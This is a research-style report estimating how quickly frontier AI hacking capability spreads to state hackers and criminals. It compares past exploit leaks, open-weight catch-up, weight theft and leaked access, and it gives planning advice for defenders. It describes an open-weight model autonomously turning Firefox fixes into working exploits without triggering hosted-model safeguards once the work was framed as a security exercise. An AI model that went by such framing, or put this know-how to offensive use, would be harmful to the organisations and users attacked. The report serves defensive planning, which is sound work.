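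The American files date from mid-2013 and the oldest part of Jian from 27 October 2014, a gap of about 16 months, although either side could have had its version earlier. APT31 then had the exploit for well over two years before Microsoft patched the flaw. The public learned where the exploit came from in February 2021. Itkin and Cohen think APT31 captured the files, perhaps when the NSA used them on a Chinese target or on a network that the Chinese were also watching.

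### Second-hand iPhone exploits

In the cases so far, hackers captured or downloaded tools, but they can also buy them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) follows a kit of 23 iPhone exploits through three users in about a year. In February 2025 a customer of a surveillance company was using parts of it. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group planted the same exploits on Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put the full kit on fake finance sites to steal cryptocurrency. Google doesn't know how the kit passed between these users but suspects a market in "second hand" exploits.

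Coruna, an iPhone hacking kit, probably originated at least partly in the United States. Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) reports that researchers suspect this. Schneier's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report in which two anonymous former employees of the contractor L3Harris said that its hacking division developed at least part of the kit. The criminals' software uses the word "lazarus" to generate web addresses, but that is not evidence of North Korean involvement.

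On 22 January 2024, Apple patched the main vulnerability that Coruna used to break into iPhones, about a year and a half before the suspected Russian spies used the kit. iVerify, a mobile security firm, still called the campaign the first known mass attack on iPhones.

A second kit, DarkSword, spread faster. Google first saw it in early November 2025 in attacks on people in Saudi Arabia, and later that month in Turkey, where a surveillance vendor was involved. By December the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna was also using DarkSword on Ukrainian websites. The kit exploited six flaws, several of which had been zero-days, and Apple had fixed all of them by iOS 26.3. The month between the first sighting and the Russian use is a minimum, because DarkSword existed before Google saw it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) points out that the first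 group's code ignored a version of the iPhone software that was already two months old, so somebody may have written that code months before the group got it.

Peter Williams, a general manager at an American defence contractor, stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker, Operation Zero, for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. The U.S. sanctioned the broker on the same day (Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network* (2026)). Operation Zero had already resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, MeriTalk reports. The Justice Department doesn't connect these tools to Coruna, and there is no sign that North Korea bought them, although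 a broker like this has little legal reason to turn away a sanctioned customer.

| Tool | Existed by | Another state's hackers had it by | Gap | Public report of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | early 2012 | April 2017 (North Korea) | over 5 years | May to December 2017 |
| EpMe, copied as Jian | mid-2013 | October 2014 (APT31) | about 16 months | February 2021 |
| DoublePulsar | not known | March 2016 (Buckeye) | not known | May 2019 |
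| Coruna | January 2024 | summer 2025 (suspected Russian group) | about 18 months | March 2026 |
| DarkSword | November 2025 | December 2025 (suspected Russian group) | a month or more | March 2026 |

WannaCry is the only case in the table that involves North Korea, and the only one in which the hackers are known to have relied on a public release. That fits the idea that North Korea depends more on what others publish than Chinese or Russian groups do, which would make open-weight models its most important route to frontier AI. But one case can't establish this, and the table wouldn't include a North Korean group that obtained a tool in 2016 and was never caught.

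### How often others find the same flaw

Hackers can also gain an equivalent capability by finding the same flaw themselves. In 2017 two groups of researchers tried to measure how often that happens, mainly to help governments decide whether to keep flaws secret.

The RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. After a year, outsiders had discovered and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a given stockpile. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted a year and a half or less, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. After finding a flaw, the researchers behind the collection typically needed 22 days to build a working exploit.

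Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined more than 2,600 flaws reported to software makers to see how often two different parties reported the same one. The rate was 12.7 percent overall, 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android phones.

Much of the difference comes from what they counted. RAND studied flaws that skilled people had chosen to turn into exploits and keep, so they were probably harder to find than the average flaw in a software maker's records. RAND also counted a flaw as found only when it became public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that critics of secrecy are concerned with a slightly different question, which is how often a hostile agency finds the same flaw and tells nobody. The RAND collection was also small and possibly unusual.

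The two rates also cover different lengths of time. RAND's 5.7 percent a year is about 0.5 percent a month if spread evenly. For Chrome, more than 60 percent of the duplicate reports came within a month of the first report, so at least 6.5 percent of all the flaws were reported twice within a month, about 13 times RAND's monthly rate.

Herr and colleagues corrected their rediscovery figures in October 2017. Their first version, from July, gave a yearly rediscovery rate as high as 19.6 percent in 2016 and suggested that rediscovery of the U.S. government's secret flaws might explain up to a third of the zero-days detected each year. The corrected version removed that estimate and lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox, because Google's automatic testing had created many of the duplicates. Herr and colleagues also mention that somebody else had already found one of five serious flaws in the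 Shadow Brokers' leak. That is a rate of 20 percent, but with only five flaws the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to over 70 percent.

A copied exploit can also look like an independent discovery. Until 2021, anyone tallying such discoveries would have counted the flaw that Jian exploits as one that the NSA and APT31 had found separately.

Brown, whose company Exodus sells exploits, thinks RAND's average life is far too long. He told Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* that the average is closer to one year and the maximum three. If secret flaws come to light at a steady rate and last *L* years on average, the share still secret after *t* years is

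*share still secret = e^(−t/L)*

| Average life of a secret flaw | Still secret after six months | Still secret after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years (Ablon and Bogart) | 93% | 48% |
| 1 year (Brown) | 61% | 0.7% |
| 3 months (assumed) | 14% | almost none |

EternalBlue stayed secret for five years, which is not unusual by RAND's average. Only about one flaw in 150 would stay secret that long by Brown's average. EternalBlue could be one of those few, since the NSA presumably had some of the best flaws in the world, but its five years fit RAND's average better.

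The last row is a guess at how AI could change these numbers, because nobody has measured rediscovery since defenders began searching their code with models like Mythos Preview. The clustering in Chrome suggests that people tend to find the same flaws at the same time, perhaps because they are testing the same new code or using the same new method. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about three years before two teams found it within days of each other. A new AI model is a new method that many people get at once, so the old rates are probably too low for the flaws such models can find.

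This affects how useful a short leak is. At RAND's rate, nearly all the flaws an intruder found in two weeks with Mythos Preview would still be secret six months later. If software makers were searching the same code with the same model, perhaps only one in seven would still be secret.

### Which of these intervals apply to AI

The five years that the NSA kept EternalBlue are a poor guide to how quickly AI capabilities spread. The NSA could keep the exploit that long because few outsiders were likely to find the same flaw, and they didn't know there was anything to find. Several laboratories are working towards better models at the same time, and they all learn what is possible from an announcement like the one for Mythos Preview. Less than five months after that announcement, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which Anthropic puts in the same class. A forecast based on EternalBlue's availability lag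 would be roughly ten times too long.

The 28 days between EternalBlue's leak and WannaCry apply only to a group that is already set up. WannaCry's makers had working ransomware and received a finished exploit. The closest equivalent is a group that already runs AI agents and replaces the model inside them with a better one. A group without that experience is closer to the hackers who adopted Claude Code and Qwen, whose lags were at most seven and eight months. Such a group also needs its own AI processors or access to someone else's, whereas EternalBlue ran on ordinary computers.

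APT31 apparently didn't understand the Jian exploit it used, which is a reason not to put too much weight on skill. But skilled people had built and tested that exploit. Code from a model may not work, and the user has to be able to tell, though the model can do much of the testing and repair itself. RAND's exploit builders typically needed 22 days, while Anthropic engineers without security training got a working exploit from Mythos Preview overnight.

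Microsoft's update stopped EternalBlue on computers that had installed it. WannaCry, NotPetya and Coruna all worked because many people hadn't updated their devices. The 59 days between the fix and WannaCry therefore reflect how slowly users install fixes more than how quickly attackers can work. They don't show how soon an attack will follow a fix today, because a model can now work out an exploit from the published fix without waiting for a leak.

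No single fix would protect against a leaked model. After the Shadow Brokers' theft, the NSA could tell Microsoft which flaw to repair. A laboratory that lost its weights could warn the public, but it would not know which flaws the thief would find. Its best option would be to run the same model over important software first, as Anthropic's partners have been doing with Mythos Preview. Repairing the flaws it found would make the stolen copy less useful, but this would be much slower than a single update and never complete. A leaked model would therefore probably stay dangerous for longer than EternalBlue did. It would be less dangerous on any given day, because few flaws are as useful to attackers as the one in SMBv1, and the thief would have to find each one.

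Buckeye and APT31 probably got their tools by capturing them in use, which wouldn't work for a model's weights. An exploit has to reach the target, who can record it, but a model stays on the attacker's or developer's computers, and only the code it writes reaches the target. Using a secret model in an operation would expose some of its exploits but not the ability to make more. Distillation is closer to what Buckeye seems to have done, because it also rebuilds something from its outputs, but it requires thousands of answers from the model and usually an account.

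Williams's method applies more directly to AI models. He was a senior manager at a firm whose business depended on secrecy, and he stole from it for three years. Model weights are far larger than exploit code, so they are harder to carry out unnoticed, but the motive and the buyers would be much the same.

Of the patterns in these earlier leaks, the long reporting delays apply most clearly to AI models, because a group that runs a stolen or downloaded model on its own computers gives outsiders even less to notice than Buckeye did. After ten weeks without a report, the earlier calculation lowered the chance that Lazarus Group had used GLM-5.3 from 50 percent to 25 percent if the average delay is two months, or to 41 percent if it is six. Buckeye's delay was 37 months, and with an average that long, the chance would fall only to 49 percent.

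## Combining the routes into one estimate

Hackers need only one route to a frontier-level model, so an estimate of the lag has to combine open-weight models, stolen weights and leaked access. Under the assumptions below, a short calculation gives a 58 percent chance that a well-prepared group will attack using a new frontier model, or one equally capable, within seven months of when the frontier model first exists.

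### The calculation

The route that first ends in a real attack sets the total lag:

*total lag = the smallest, over all routes, of (availability lag + adoption lag)*

The order of the steps matters, because hackers may not use the first route that opens. Suppose a group could steal a model's weights in month four but would need three more months to find processors and get the model running. It could also download an equally capable open-weight model in month five and start using it a month later. The group would get the stolen weights first, but it would be using the downloaded model by month six and the stolen one by month seven, so the total lag is six months.

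Nobody knows these dates in advance, so the calculation uses probabilities. Suppose the routes are independent, which means that news about one of them tells you nothing about the others. Then:

*chance that some route is open by month t = 1 − (chance that route 1 is still closed) × (chance that route 2 is still closed) × …*

The worked case has three assumptions, which are illustrative:

- There is a 50 percent chance that an open-weight equal exists by month six.
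- Each month there is a 3 percent chance of a lasting leak, one that gives the hackers a permanent copy of the weights.
- The hackers need one month to put the model to use, however they got it.

The chance of six months without a leak is 0.97⁶, or about 0.83. The chance that both routes are still closed is 0.5 × 0.83, or about 0.42, so there is a 58 percent chance that at least one has opened by month six. Adoption takes another month, so the chance of use by month seven is also 58 percent. That estimate would be 50 percent if there were no leaks, and 73 percent if the chance of a leak were 10 percent a month instead of 3.

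Estimates for other months require a full probability curve for the open-weight route. The next table assumes a bell curve centred on month six with a standard deviation of two months, so an open-weight model of equal capability has about a two-thirds chance of arriving between months four and eight.

| Monthly chance of a lasting leak | Use by month 4 | Use by month 7 | Use by month 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
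| 0% | 7% | 50% | 93% |
| 3% | 15% | 58% | 95% |
| 10% | 32% | 73% | 97% |

Leaks matter most in the early months. A 3 percent leak rate doubles the chance of use by month four, but it barely changes the chance by month ten, when the hackers can almost certainly download an equally capable model.

The estimate depends more on the open-weight date than on the leak rate. Moving the centre of the bell curve for that date from month six to month eight lowers the estimate from 58 percent to 30 percent, while moving it to month four raises the estimate to 87 percent.

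### Replacing the assumptions with evidence

| Input | What the evidence suggests | Section |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight equal | 4 to 7 months behind on most hacking tests, possibly longer after a sudden jump | "How far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking" |
| Theft of weights | about 2% a month, with anything from 0.1% to over 10% defensible | "Theft of models and leaked access" |
| Adoption | weeks for a group that already runs such models, up to 7 or 8 months for a new kind of tool | "What state hackers have been seen doing with AI" |

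For Lazarus Group, the 3 percent leak rate is probably too high, because weights stolen by another government might never reach the group. If one stolen model in four did, which is a guess, the rate would be 0.5 percent a month and the chance of use by month seven would be 51 percent. The open-weight route therefore accounts for nearly all of North Korea's risk. The full 2 percent might apply to a Chinese group whose own government stole the model, which would make the chance of use by month seven 56 percent.

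The adoption lag moves the estimated date later. A group that needs seven months to learn a new kind of tool has a 58 percent chance of using it by month 13 instead of month seven.

GLM-5.3's weights came out about six months after Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview. If the two models really are equally capable, this case, the only recent one, fits the assumption about open weights fairly well.

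### What the calculation gets wrong

The routes aren't independent. Better hacking models could help spies break into laboratories in the same months that open-weight developers are catching up, and a crackdown on fraudulent accounts would slow both distillation and illicit access. Links like these make routes open or close together, which makes the combined chance lower than it would be if the routes were independent, because a leak adds nothing if the hackers could already download an equally capable model. Other links have the opposite effect. If Chinese laboratories fell behind, for example, China would have more reason to steal.

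With a 3 percent leak rate, assuming independence can make the 58 percent estimate wrong by at most about nine points. The chance of a leak within six months is 17 percent at that rate. If leaks happened only when an equally capable open-weight model had also arrived, the chance that some route is open by month six would be 50 percent. If leaks happened only when no such model had arrived, it would be 67 percent. With a 10 percent leak rate, the limits are 50 and 97 percent, so the independence assumption matters far more.

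Uncertainty about the leak rate also lowers the estimate a little. If the rate is equally likely to be zero or 20 percent a month, it averages 10 percent, but the chance of an open route by month six is 68 percent, compared with 73 percent for a steady 10 percent rate. At 20 percent, a leak probably happens early and the later months add little, so the higher chance of a leak doesn't make up for the cases with no leaks.

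The open-weight route already includes distillation. A forecaster who also listed it as a third route, with a 20 percent chance of opening by month six, would raise the combined estimate from 58 to 67 percent without any new evidence.

Temporary access needs different treatment, because counting the Mythos Preview leak as an open route would make the availability lag zero and put every later month at 100 percent, even after the developer closed the leak. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a leak like this each month and each one lasts half a month. The chance of at least one leak in six months is 47 percent, but outsiders have access only about 5 percent of the time (half a month in every ten and a half). The 47 percent figure is more useful for assessing a group that wants to collect a few zero-days and save them, and the 5 percent figure for one that needs the model throughout a long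 break-in.

The hackers may also ignore a model they could easily get, because their old methods still work. If there is a one-in-three chance that a group ignores the model, the 58 percent falls to 39 percent.

The same lag in months also means a larger gap in ability when the frontier moves faster. IAPS reports a UK government assessment that AI hacking capabilities now double every four months, compared with every eight months before. If open-weight models stayed exactly one doubling behind, their lag would fall from eight months to four without their getting any closer in ability. If they stayed seven months behind, frontier models would go from 1.8 times as capable as the open-weight models to 3.4 times.

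Sudden jumps in capability cause a similar problem. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview had a seven-month lead. Adding all of it to a usual lag of six months would give 13 months, about twice as long as an open-weight model probably took to match Mythos Preview.

Finally, the calculation compares models, but hackers attack with a model and its harness. The American consulting firm Booz Allen, which does cyber security work for the U.S. government, tested nine American and nine Chinese models on finding flaws and on carrying an attack through a network. CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos scored 80 and was the only model to complete a whole attack without human help. A Claude Sonnet model scored 13 by itself but performed about as well as Mythos when the testers put it in an attack harness. If that holds outside the test, a group with a good harness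 might not have to wait for an open-weight model as strong as Mythos. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) also urges the United States to invest in AI for offence and defence. The firm sells that kind of work, so an independent repeat of the harness result would be valuable.

### What forecasters expected in 2026

Most published forecasts cover only one input to the calculation, the date when a Chinese or open-weight model would match Mythos Preview. They differ mainly in their starting points.

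Some forecasters seem to have relied on the usual gap between open and closed models. IAPS added seven months to the announcement of Mythos Preview and got November 2026. Lambert, in Interconnects, said the usual delay was 6 to 18 months, but he was not making a prediction about this model. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, expected "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up at finding bugs, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. He thought every ransomware gang would then be able to find and exploit flaws at very little cost, without leaving traces for the police. Wharton professor Ethan Mollick thought only three companies had the capability in April and that Chinese models could match it within nine months. Blockchain News' *Mythos Cyber Capabilities*, which summarises his post, adds that these might be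 open-weight models, the only kind North Korea's hackers could simply download.

Jack Clark of Anthropic reasoned from how the ability arose. In mid-April he said Mythos was "not a special model" and that its skill should be expected whenever a laboratory trains a really big model. He said other companies would have similar systems in a few months, and open-weight models from China would follow "a year to a year and a half later" (Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026)).

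In June, Z.ai co-founder Jie Tang told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports this as a promise about Z.ai's own GLM models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about seven weeks after Tang's forecast. Tang probably knew what his company was training, so his forecast is better evidence of Z.ai's plans than of how well people can predict the lag.

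The website behind Citizen Hacker's *When does the capability Anthropic refused to release become available to everyone?* extrapolates benchmark scores to forecast when an open-weight model will match Mythos on all three of its tests, which cover scientific reasoning, software engineering and hacking. It fits an S-shaped curve to the best score so far on each test. On the reasoning test, the best open model had 88.4 percent and Mythos 94.5, and the gap was closing by about 2 points a quarter. At that rate it would close in about nine months, and the site projected that software engineering would take longer.

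The site's date is too late if a model can hack as well as Mythos without matching it on science questions. The date could also be too early, because the site's method measures hacking ability with CyberGym, which no longer separates the leading models.

### How the forecasts turned out

Scoring these forecasts requires deciding which open-weight model, if any, first matched Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic named GLM-5.3 on 29 September.

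Two other assessments are less favourable to GLM-5.3. The security company Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leaders. Epoch AI's Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that its overall hacking score matches that of the best closed models 6 to 7 months earlier. Counted back from the release of the weights, that would be January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which would put GLM-5.3 closer to Claude Opus 4.6.

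The table therefore uses two possible dates, 28 August for GLM-5.3 and 4 November for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the later candidate.

| Forecaster | Forecast | If GLM-5.3 was the equal | If Kimi K3.1 Pro was the equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamos | about 6 months, so early October 2026 | 6 weeks too late | 4 weeks too early |
| IAPS | 7 months, so early November 2026 | 10 weeks too late | right to within days |
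| Lambert | usually 6 to 18 months | at least 6 weeks too late | right, near the early end |
| Mollick | within 9 months, so by early January 2027 | right | right |
| Tang | before the end of 2026 | right | right |
| Clark | 12 to 18 months, so April to October 2027 | at least 7 months too late | at least 5 months too late |

If neither model was good enough, Stamos and IAPS were too early, and the others still have time.

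The choice between GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro changes the scores for Stamos, IAPS and Lambert only slightly. Their forecasts were all within about ten weeks of either date, which is good for a first attempt at an unfamiliar question. Mollick and Tang scored best partly because they named a deadline, so an earlier arrival still counts as correct.

The accuracy of Clark's forecast depends on how one reads his sentence. Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026) reports the same remark as "within a year and a half", which turns his range into a deadline that GLM-5.3 may already have met. The longer quotation reads more like a range of dates, and that range may start from when other companies caught up, which would make it later still. Either way, five and a half months after he spoke, Clark's colleagues at Anthropic announced that such models had arrived.

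All six forecasts are about the same event, so they are weaker evidence than six forecasts about different models would be. None of the forecasters gave a date by which a sanctioned group would attack with such a model. Stamos came closest, but his remark about ransomware gangs only described what they would be able to do. By October, ransomware criminals were using AI agents in break-ins, but that isn't evidence that every gang could find its own zero-days.

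A prominent forecast by Booz Allen isn't due until around February or March 2027. The firm expected most of the other 17 models it tested to match Mythos within six months. Released models don't improve by themselves, so it presumably meant their successors or the same models with better harnesses. Eight of the 17 are American, so "most" would have to include at least one Chinese model. The models were far behind Mythos when tested. Grok-4.5 scored 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46, both more than 30 points lower, though the firm has since tested newer models and revised its rankings.

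### Agents that could run a whole campaign

The same reasoning can give a rough date for a capability that doesn't exist yet, such as an AI agent that carries out a month-long break-in with no human help. The Lyptus Research figures give a starting point of 3.1 hours of expert work in February 2026, at a 50 percent success rate, doubling every 5.7 months. If the trend continues,

*months to wait = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ current length)*

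A working month is about 160 hours, 5.7 doublings above the length of task that models can complete now. Models would reach it in 32 months, in October 2028. If the length doubles every four months, the faster pace in the UK government's assessment, they would reach it in 23 months, in January 2028. Adding seven months for the hackers to get and use an equal model gives dates between August 2028 and May 2029.

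These dates could easily be too early or too late. A 50% success rate is too low for an operation in which one noisy mistake alerts the victim, and tests on separate tasks don't measure whether an agent can stay hidden for weeks. But Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, so capable agents could arrive sooner. The first ones would probably need a lot of processors, so rich states could run them before smaller criminal groups could.

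The two forecast dates for the first such agent are nine months apart, which is longer than the seven months we estimate it would take to reach the hackers. For abilities this far off, better forecasts of the frontier would help defenders more than a better estimate of the lag.

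## How defenders can plan around an uncertain lag

Defenders don't need to know exactly how long the lag is. They need to know whether they will finish their repairs before it runs out, which depends on one inequality:

*delay before starting + time to fix < lag*

Suppose the lag is six months, and a hospital needs two months to find money and staff for a security project and five months to do the work. The hospital would finish a month after hackers could first attack it with the new capability. If it could start the work immediately, or cut the work to three months, it would finish a month before then.

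The lag starts when the capability first exists, but most defenders hear about it later. Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it on 7 April 2026. If the lag is six months, a hospital that learned of the model that day had about four and a half months to prepare.

### Why to plan on a short lag

It is tempting to take the middle estimate of the lag and plan to finish on that date. Under the assumptions that gave a 58 percent chance of an attack by month seven, a defender who finishes at month six is still too late 41 percent of the time. The same assumptions give these results for other plans:

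| Plan | Finished by | Chance that the hackers are ready first |
|---|---|---|
| Wait two months, then fix in five | month 7 | 58% |
| Start at once, fix in five | month 5 | 26% |
| Start at once, fix the most exposed systems in three | month 3 | 8% |

How much a defender should pay to hurry depends on what an attack would cost. Say that finishing one month sooner costs *c* in overtime, contractors and interrupted services. Say also that each month in which the hackers are ready and the defender isn't costs *h* on average. Finishing a month sooner saves *h* only if the hackers are already ready by then. The defender should therefore keep bringing the finish date forward until

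*chance that the hackers are already ready = c ÷ h*

If a month of exposure costs ten times as much as finishing a month sooner, the right finish date is the one at which there is a 10 percent chance that attackers already have the capability. On the same assumptions, that is a little over three months. The middle estimate, about six and a half months, is the right target only if a month of exposure costs twice as much as finishing a month sooner, which seems unlikely for a hospital or a cryptocurrency exchange.

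No repair plan can cover the shortest lag. A group of hobbyists was using Mythos Preview the day Anthropic announced it, and nobody can repair a hospital's network in a day. Defenders can realistically plan to repair the most exposed systems in three or four months and rely until then on defences that work even against unknown flaws.

### How little time a published fix leaves

The same inequality applies to a single flaw, with the lag measured in hours or days. The best evidence is Epoch AI's October 2026 experiment on Firefox's patch gap. Ament and colleagues set up GLM-5.3 to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. For each Firefox release, they gave the model the browser, a few simple tools and the information that was public on release day. They told it to look for fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, and then let it work alone.

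Mozilla describes security fixes as ordinary improvements to avoid drawing attention to them, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*. GLM-5.3 still recognised the fixes that mattered and chose which flaws to combine to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. The model succeeded against all six versions current between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest success took 12 hours, and no attempt ran for more than 48 hours.

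The cost of about $1,000 per version excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early tests and a realistic offline environment for them. A hacking group would also have to pay for some of that preparation, but only once.

A published fix wasn't always enough for GLM-5.3 to build a working attack. In one attempt, it used an upcoming fix to work out how to read and change the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections still kept it from reaching the file. It diagnosed crashes, dropped approaches that failed and added stages until the attack worked. For the newest versions, it needed an unpublished flaw, which it found by itself in every attempt. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. The same attacks should now be harder, but a model that can find a missing stage itself is more dangerous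 than one that can only read fixes.

The same approach produced nothing comparable against Google Chrome after about $100,000 of spending. Ament and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Their work set off no safeguards at any company that hosted GLM-5.3, including Z.ai. They had described it as a security exercise, and a real attacker could just as easily make the same claim.

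Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If a fix becomes public at a random point in that cycle, it ships three and a half days later on average, and an attacker who needs two days to exploit the flaw is ready before the release five times out of seven. Users then need more time to install the update. Cornelißen reports that Epoch AI worries most about router software and phone operating systems, where updates often take weeks or months.

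Keeping source code secret gives limited protection. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview used 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, to build eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine. From 18 fixes to Firefox, which is open source, it built eight working exploits. Epoch AI hasn't tested whether open-weight models can do the same with closed software, but expects the threat to grow.

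#### From disclosure to attack

Broader data show the same trend. IAPS reports that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to a working exploit fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The figures come from a public tracker that matched 3,529 flaws with exploits.

The last number probably exaggerates the change. If the tracker groups flaws by when they became public, a flaw from spring 2026 that attackers first exploit in 2027 can't be in the data yet, so the latest average includes only flaws that were exploited quickly. The tracker also leaves out flaws that nobody exploits, and attackers exploited only about 1 percent of the more than 48,000 flaws catalogued in 2025.

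But many organisations cannot install fixes within even the 2025 figure of 23 days. In a 2024 survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, only 15 percent installed fixes monthly or more often. An organisation that installs fixes every three months leaves a flaw open for about six and a half weeks on average. Nearly half of the respondents cited a shortage of staff or expertise, and nearly half feared having to stop operations.

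Faster patching also can't help when the attack comes before the patch. Of the flaws known to have been exploited in 2025, attackers were using 29 percent on or before the day they became public, up from 24 percent a year earlier.

### Steve Blank's proposal to time the defenders

Few organisations know how long they take to start or finish a repair, so they can't calculate their own side of the inequality. In *Anthropic Mythos*, the entrepreneur Steve Blank argues that every company and government agency should record, for each important system, the time from identifying a needed change to running it in production. They would then treat every organisational obstacle, such as a slow approval, as a defect to remove.

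Blank proposes exercises between attacking and defending teams to estimate how quickly new flaws appear compared with how quickly defenders deal with them. Blank also suggests that buyers of security tools specify a required speed instead of a list of features.

He argues that the need is urgent because AI hacking ability doubles every four months, so a response that is fast enough today would be eight times too slow in a year and 64 times too slow in two. That holds only if defenders must respond twice as fast each time the models become twice as capable, which nobody has shown. A model that can handle longer attacks doesn't necessarily shorten the time a hospital has to install a fix.

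A defender could time how long a harmless change takes to reach each of its machines. This measurement is useful even if the forecast of the lag is wrong, because it replaces guesses about update speed with numbers. The slowest machines matter more than the average, because an intruder needs only one that missed the update.

Blank expects small organisations, including county water utilities, regional hospitals and school districts, to stay unpatched for years whatever large companies do. Measuring how quickly they patch would at least show which of them need someone else to do it.

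### Measures that use the lag

#### Early access for defenders

Project Glasswing aims to shorten the delay before defenders start work, and Fasano and colleagues credit it with finding more than 10,000 flaws before attackers had similar models. In the clearest case, CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla used the project's model to help fix 14 months' worth of flaws in 30 days.

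Yet GLM-5.3 broke into Firefox that autumn, working from Mozilla's own fixes. Finding more flaws therefore creates more work for everyone who has to ship and install the fixes. In *a year to fix security*, the developer jyn argues that AI can now find and fix flaws quickly enough, and that the remaining difficulty is deploying the fixes.

The length of the head start depends on the skill. SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* describes tests that put GLM-5.2 in roughly the same range as Mythos at spotting flaws in targeted tasks. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, about ten weeks after Anthropic launched Glasswing. For writing exploits, the head start was probably closer to five months.

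IAPS criticises how Anthropic distributed the help. At launch, Anthropic offered its partners $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, although volunteers maintain much of the software large companies depend on. The Linux Foundation was the only known open-source participant. The main makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Rockwell, weren't among the named participants, though Anthropic hadn't named them all.

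The think tank proposes a second Glasswing for makers of industrial equipment, and public money for finding flaws in open-source software. It points to a German programme that pays both the people who find flaws and the volunteers who fix them. Paying the finders matters because a researcher can often earn more by selling a serious flaw to a broker than by reporting it.

Wider access also makes a leak more likely, because every new partner adds people who could let an outsider in, as a contractor's employee apparently did with Mythos Preview. But it shortens the delay for more defenders, so a laboratory has to weigh how many more flaws each new group of partners will fix against the added risk.

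#### Faster patching and security baselines

Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship and move them from test versions to users sooner. They also advise against fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. These changes take less work than rewriting software, but they conflict with how open-source projects work. Fewer people review a private fix, and a rushed update is more likely to break something. Waiting to fix a flaw also leaves users exposed to anyone who already knows about it.

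Organisations that use software but don't make it can do the equivalent by installing updates automatically wherever a failed update wouldn't be dangerous. That rules out equipment such as hospital scanners and water pumps. IAPS wants Congress to pay for help with those cases, including more money for the federal services that scan public bodies' networks for known flaws. It also wants Congress to restore funding for the centre through which American states and local governments share warnings about attacks.

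Security baselines are the ordinary protections every organisation should have, such as updated software, accounts with limited access and two-factor logins. AISI points to advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to invest in them and to use AI in defence. They matter more now because the British and American institutes think Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself.

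Baselines also cover attacks that have nothing to do with new flaws. In Google's 2025 data, quoted by IAPS, attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in 32 percent of the cases where investigators could identify the entry method. They used voice phishing (phoning the victim) in 11 percent and stolen passwords in 9 percent. An organisation that patched perfectly would still face the other two-thirds, a category that includes North Korea's fake job interviews.

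#### Revoking access and adding layers

A defender that has rehearsed cutting off a compromised account can limit the damage from an attack it failed to prevent. Binance had to invent its procedure while thieves were emptying its wallets. In a rehearsal, the security team chooses an employee's account, withdraws every permission it has, including access to internal services the team may have forgotten, and times the work. The main drawback of cutting off accounts is disruption, because a false alarm could lock out someone a hospital needs. Staff also need another way to reach critical systems.

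Layered defenses are the best protection against a lag of zero, because they can work even when defenders don't know about the flaw. According to CryptoSlate, a serious browser attack would need a bug to get in, a leak of information about the computer's memory, an escape from the sandbox and further tricks to make it reliable. The attack fails if any one layer holds. If a hacker has an even chance of beating each of three independent layers, the chance of beating all three is one in eight.

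Real layers aren't independent, though. In its attacks on the newest Firefox versions, GLM-5.3 got past the browser's remaining protections with the same unpublished flaw each time, so one weakness can defeat what looks like several layers. Defenders can add layers outside the program that are more likely to fail separately, such as keeping important files on another machine or requiring a person with a different device to approve a large payment.

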